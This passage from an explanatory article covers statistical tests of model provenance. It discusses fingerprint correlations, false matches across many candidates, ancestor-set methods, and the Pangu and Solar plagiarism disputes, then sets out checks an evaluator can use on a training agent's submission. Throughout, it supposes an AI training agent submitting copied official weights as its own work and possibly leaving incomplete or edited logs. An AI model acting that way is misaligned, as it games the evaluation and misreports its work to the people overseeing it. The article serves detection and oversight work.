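| The tests always agree | 95 | 299 | 24% |

Two fingerprints of the same weights are probably closer to the last row than to the second. The method behind the Pangu accusation uses the standard deviation of each attention matrix, and *Who Built This Model?* uses each matrix's overall size. If a matrix's entries average zero, its size is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of entries. Matrices of the same kind normally have the same shape in every layer, so the two methods' curves differ only by a constant factor. Both methods then give the same correlation between two models, and running the second adds no new evidence.

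Weight tests and behavioural tests can share errors, because training on data similar to the developer's can move both an honest model's weights and its answers towards the official release. A mistake by the evaluator can also affect every comparison. If the evaluator saved Qwen3-1.7B under the name Qwen3-1.7B-Base, hashes, weight differences and behavioural tests would all give wrong results. A download log is more useful as a second source because its errors have different causes.

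The second test also has to be reasonably accurate. Wu and colleagues found in *TokenPrint* that a random pair from the same lineage group scored higher than a random pair from different groups 86% of the time. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of unrelated pairs would catch about 45% of related ones. A match would then multiply the odds by nine and raise the 24% in the illustration to 74%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Such a match could help confirm that a submission came from another model family, but not identify a copied official release.

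If a test reports a match for nearly every pair of models, a match barely changes the odds that a submission was substituted. For example, Liu and colleagues report that CKA, a common measure of similarity between models' internal activations, was high even for clearly unrelated models.

### Searching through many candidates

An evaluator who doesn't know where a submission came from may compare it with thousands of public models. If each comparison has a false positive rate *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *M* candidates is

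1 − (1 − *f*)^*M*.

If each comparison with a candidate model has a 1% chance of a false match, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 39% for 50 candidates and almost 100% for 1,000, where the evaluator should expect about ten. Public models are often near-copies of one another, so false matches to them tend to occur together, and the real chance of getting any is usually lower. But a false match with one popular model may then come with matches to dozens of models derived from it, which can look like overwhelming evidence.

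The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the total chance of a false match below 1% with 1,000 candidates, each comparison may have an error rate of only one in 100,000. This works whether or not the errors are independent. It requires a test whose error rate is known at that level, which rules out thresholds set from a few dozen or a few hundred pairs.

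The correction has little effect on tests that calculate p-values from the weights. When Zhang (2025) tested the embedding-table method on the LeaFBench benchmark in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, moving the threshold anywhere between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ changed none of the results. Multiplying a p-value that small by a thousand, or by the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, would still leave it far below 0.001.

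However, these p-values only protect against chance matches between unrelated models. To choose among descendants of the assigned base, the evaluator has to compare weight differences, which have no exact p-value. The evaluator can instead run the entire search on honest models it has trained and record the best match for each. If those matches never exceed 0.4, a submission with a best match of 0.45 should be investigated further, and one at 0.999 is very hard to explain innocently.

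### A set of possible ancestors

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing all the candidates together. The method returns a set of possible ancestors, which may be empty. It needs only the models' responses to the same prompts, not their weights.

The method first measures how far each candidate's response to each prompt is from the submission's, for example by checking whether they give the same next word. It then works as follows:

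1. It finds the candidate with the smallest average distance, relative to the average for all candidates and adjusted for how much the distances vary.
2. For each prompt, it shuffles the distances among the candidates at random and finds the smallest average again. It repeats this 1,000 times.
3. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest average is at least as extreme as the real one.
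4. If the p-value is at most *α*, usually 0.05, it moves the closest candidate into the set and starts again with the others. Otherwise it stops.

If *A* is the set of true ancestors among the candidates and *Â* is the set that the method returns, the guarantee is

P(*A* ⊆ *Â*) ≥ 1 − *α*

as the number of prompts grows without limit. The proof assumes that the prompts are independent of one another, that the distances don't have extreme outliers, and that no two equally distant candidates always respond identically.

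The guarantee limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, but not the number of other models included in the set. A method that always returned every candidate would satisfy it. An evaluator about to make an accusation needs protection against wrongly identifying a model as an ancestor. The p-value gives some protection, because if all candidates are equally far from the submission, the method returns a non-empty set at most 5% of the time. But unrelated models are rarely equally far away, since some have training data more similar to the submission's than others do.

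Suppose four unrelated candidates have average distances of 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.61. With 100,000 prompts, the number Qiu and colleagues used, chance would move each average by only about 0.0015, so in principle the first candidate would look significantly closer and enter the set. A second theorem shows that the method is very likely to return exactly the right set if every true ancestor is closer than every unrelated model by a clear margin, but an evaluator can't check that margin without already knowing which candidates are ancestors.

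The experimental results are much better than this worry suggests. Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models with up to 3 billion weights from Hugging Face, 377 of them derived from others. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both of them 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. In a separate test with 100 derived models and 100 that had no ancestor among the candidates, precision and recall both stayed above 97%.

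Methods that check candidates one at a time did worse as the number of candidates grew. With 50 candidates, REEF, which uses CKA, had a reported recall of about 0.1. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to REEF wrongly classifying many underived models as derived. That error would normally lower precision rather than recall, so the figure may be the share of underived models that REEF cleared.

The experiments filled the candidate lists with randomly chosen unrelated models, so they provide little evidence about close relatives. Qiu and colleagues note that for submissions with one true ancestor or none, a longer list made mistakes more likely because it could include similar models from the true source's family. An evaluator of training agents always has this problem. A set containing both the assigned base and the official release would be unsurprising whether the submission was honest or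 a copy of the release.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score" in disputes. It averaged more than 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for derived models. A high score means that no candidate stood out from the rest. It isn't the probability that the model is original, because a model copied from a donor missing from the list could score just as high. Qiu and colleagues describe provenance tools as a first screening before closer checks, and the set here is also best used that way.

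### Pangu and Qwen

Disputes between human developers show how these errors happen in practice. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), published under the name HonestAGI, accused Huawei of making Pangu Pro MoE by "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means expanding an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, and then training it further.

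Yoon and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer. They normalized each of the four curves to mean zero and standard deviation one, then correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Curves for the MLP matrices also looked very similar. As a check, they showed that models with a documented common origin had nearly identical curves, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

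This was reasonable evidence that the method would recognise a derived model. The evidence that it would not match unrelated models was much weaker, because the paper compared only twelve models, and correlations within the Qwen family already reached 0.9. The paper warns in its limitations section that the method may be unreliable for models with fewer than a billion weights, but it does not estimate a false positive rate. The four correlations also aren't four independent tests, since they come from the same layers of the same two models.

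In the later test in *Who Built This Model?*, 19% of unrelated pairs scored above 0.927, which gives a very rough idea of how strong that score was as evidence. Even if every derived model scored that high, such a score would multiply the odds of copying by only about five. Someone who thought the accusation was 5% likely to be true beforehand should then have thought it about 22% likely.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July 2025, a day after the paper appeared. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its team had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

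*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had marked open-source code as the licences required. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but code can be reused without the weights. Commenters on Chinese developer forums objected that standard deviations were not enough to establish copying.

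The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy remained. Zhang's paper lists Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin" and says its method is not designed for direct accusations. The public evidence does seem to have left the model's origin unclear.

### Solar Open and GLM

The second dispute began on 1 January 2026, when Ko Seok-hyeon, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage was taking part in a government project that required companies to train their models from scratch, so copying weights would have broken the rules.

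Ko's evidence was the cosine similarity, 96.8% according to press reports, between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the values passing through each layer. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so two sets of them point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin. The same score would be strong evidence of a common origin if it came from ordinary weight matrices, whose entries are spread around zero.

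The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have opposite patterns, but their cosine similarity is 0.987. If two long lists have unrelated patterns, and the standard deviation of each is *r* times its mean, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + *r*²), which is 0.99 when *r* is 0.1.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later reached the same conclusion about its own evidence. It subtracted each list's mean before comparing them, which turns the cosine into an ordinary correlation. It also added two comparisons that the original accusation should have included: INTELLECT-3, a model known to be fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model from Microsoft.

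| Pair | Cosine | Correlation after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3, fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi was even closer to both models than they were to each other. In the original data, Solar's layers also had an average cosine of 0.950 with the GLM layers in the same position and 0.940 with those in other positions. If Solar were a copy, its layers should match those in the same position much better than the rest.

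Upstage responded faster and with a different kind of evidence. On 2 January it held a public briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints there, called the similarity a statistical illusion and asked for an apology. The Asia Business Daily soon reported that the controversy was settled.

Sionic AI's revised analysis removed the reason for suspicion, but the company did not conclude that it proved Solar's independence. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and Sionic AI recommended further tests on the rest. Upstage's logs and checkpoints supported its account of the training, but showing them at a briefing is weaker evidence than letting someone re-run part of the training, since a developer could show selected or invented records.

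In both disputes, the accusers treated a high similarity as unusual before comparing enough unrelated models. Evaluators of training agents can avoid this by making those comparisons before the first run, when nobody has a result to defend.

### An order of checks

Before testing a submission, the evaluator should confirm the hashes of the reference files, so that a mislabelled base model doesn't lead to a false accusation. The evaluator can then run the checks in order, starting with those that take the least work. The table applies when the agent had to start from a base model and the rules forbid using the official release.

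| Check | What a suspicious result shows | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hashes of files and tensors (seconds) | If all the weights match, the submission is a copy of a known model | Very little, since any training changes the hashes |
| 2. Descent from the assigned base (minutes) | A different starting model or rearranged weights | The submission belongs to the right family, like the official release |
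| 3. Share of the official weight difference (minutes) | Near 1, the official post-training is in the submission. In between, it may be a merge or the result of similar data | The official release is probably not the source, but another team's model could be |
| 4. Logs and the checkpoint's recorded parents (minutes to hours) | A download or an unexplained checkpoint, which may identify the donor | The agent's account is plausible, if the logs are complete and the agent could not edit them |
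| 5. The largest jump in the training trace, with a re-run of that segment (minutes) | The recorded step did not produce the next checkpoint, or the record is incomplete | That segment is genuine |
| 6. A re-run of the whole job (up to ten hours) | The record does not explain the submitted weights | The recorded training produced the submission |

A full hash match with the official release is enough to reject a submission without a re-run, although the agent may only have mixed up two names by mistake. The evidence is almost as strong when the cosine and the projection *a* are both close to 1, provided that honest runs on the same task come nowhere near those values.

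If the submission fails the test of descent, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with a test that tolerates reordered units, and rule out a format conversion as the cause. A very small p-value against a model from another family would then identify the source, but the evaluator can reject the submission without identifying the source.

Behavioural tests belong between the third and fourth checks, for submissions whose weights are hard to compare. They should not decide a case alone unless the submission's responses are almost identical to those of a known model.

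A checker should use a re-run to decide the case when it rests on a statistical flag, when the official share is neither high nor low, or when the weights and the logs disagree. Re-running only these cases is also practical. In the illustration, a test would flag about four runs in 300, three of them honest. Re-running all four would take at most 40 processor-hours, compared with up to 3,000 for the original 300 runs.

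If the re-run starts from the verified base, uses only the recorded data and reproduces the submitted weights, the evaluator should overrule the flag. If the weights differ, the evaluator has to rule out innocent causes and then run the final script on a clean machine. If that script produced a much weaker model, that would be serious evidence against the agent, especially if the logs also showed a download or a checkpoint with no recorded parent.

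Sometimes the records are too incomplete to establish where the submitted weights came from. If the rules required a reproducible record, the evaluator can refuse to count the score because the agent did not provide one. Calling the submission substituted would still require evidence that the weights came from somewhere other than the agent's own training run.
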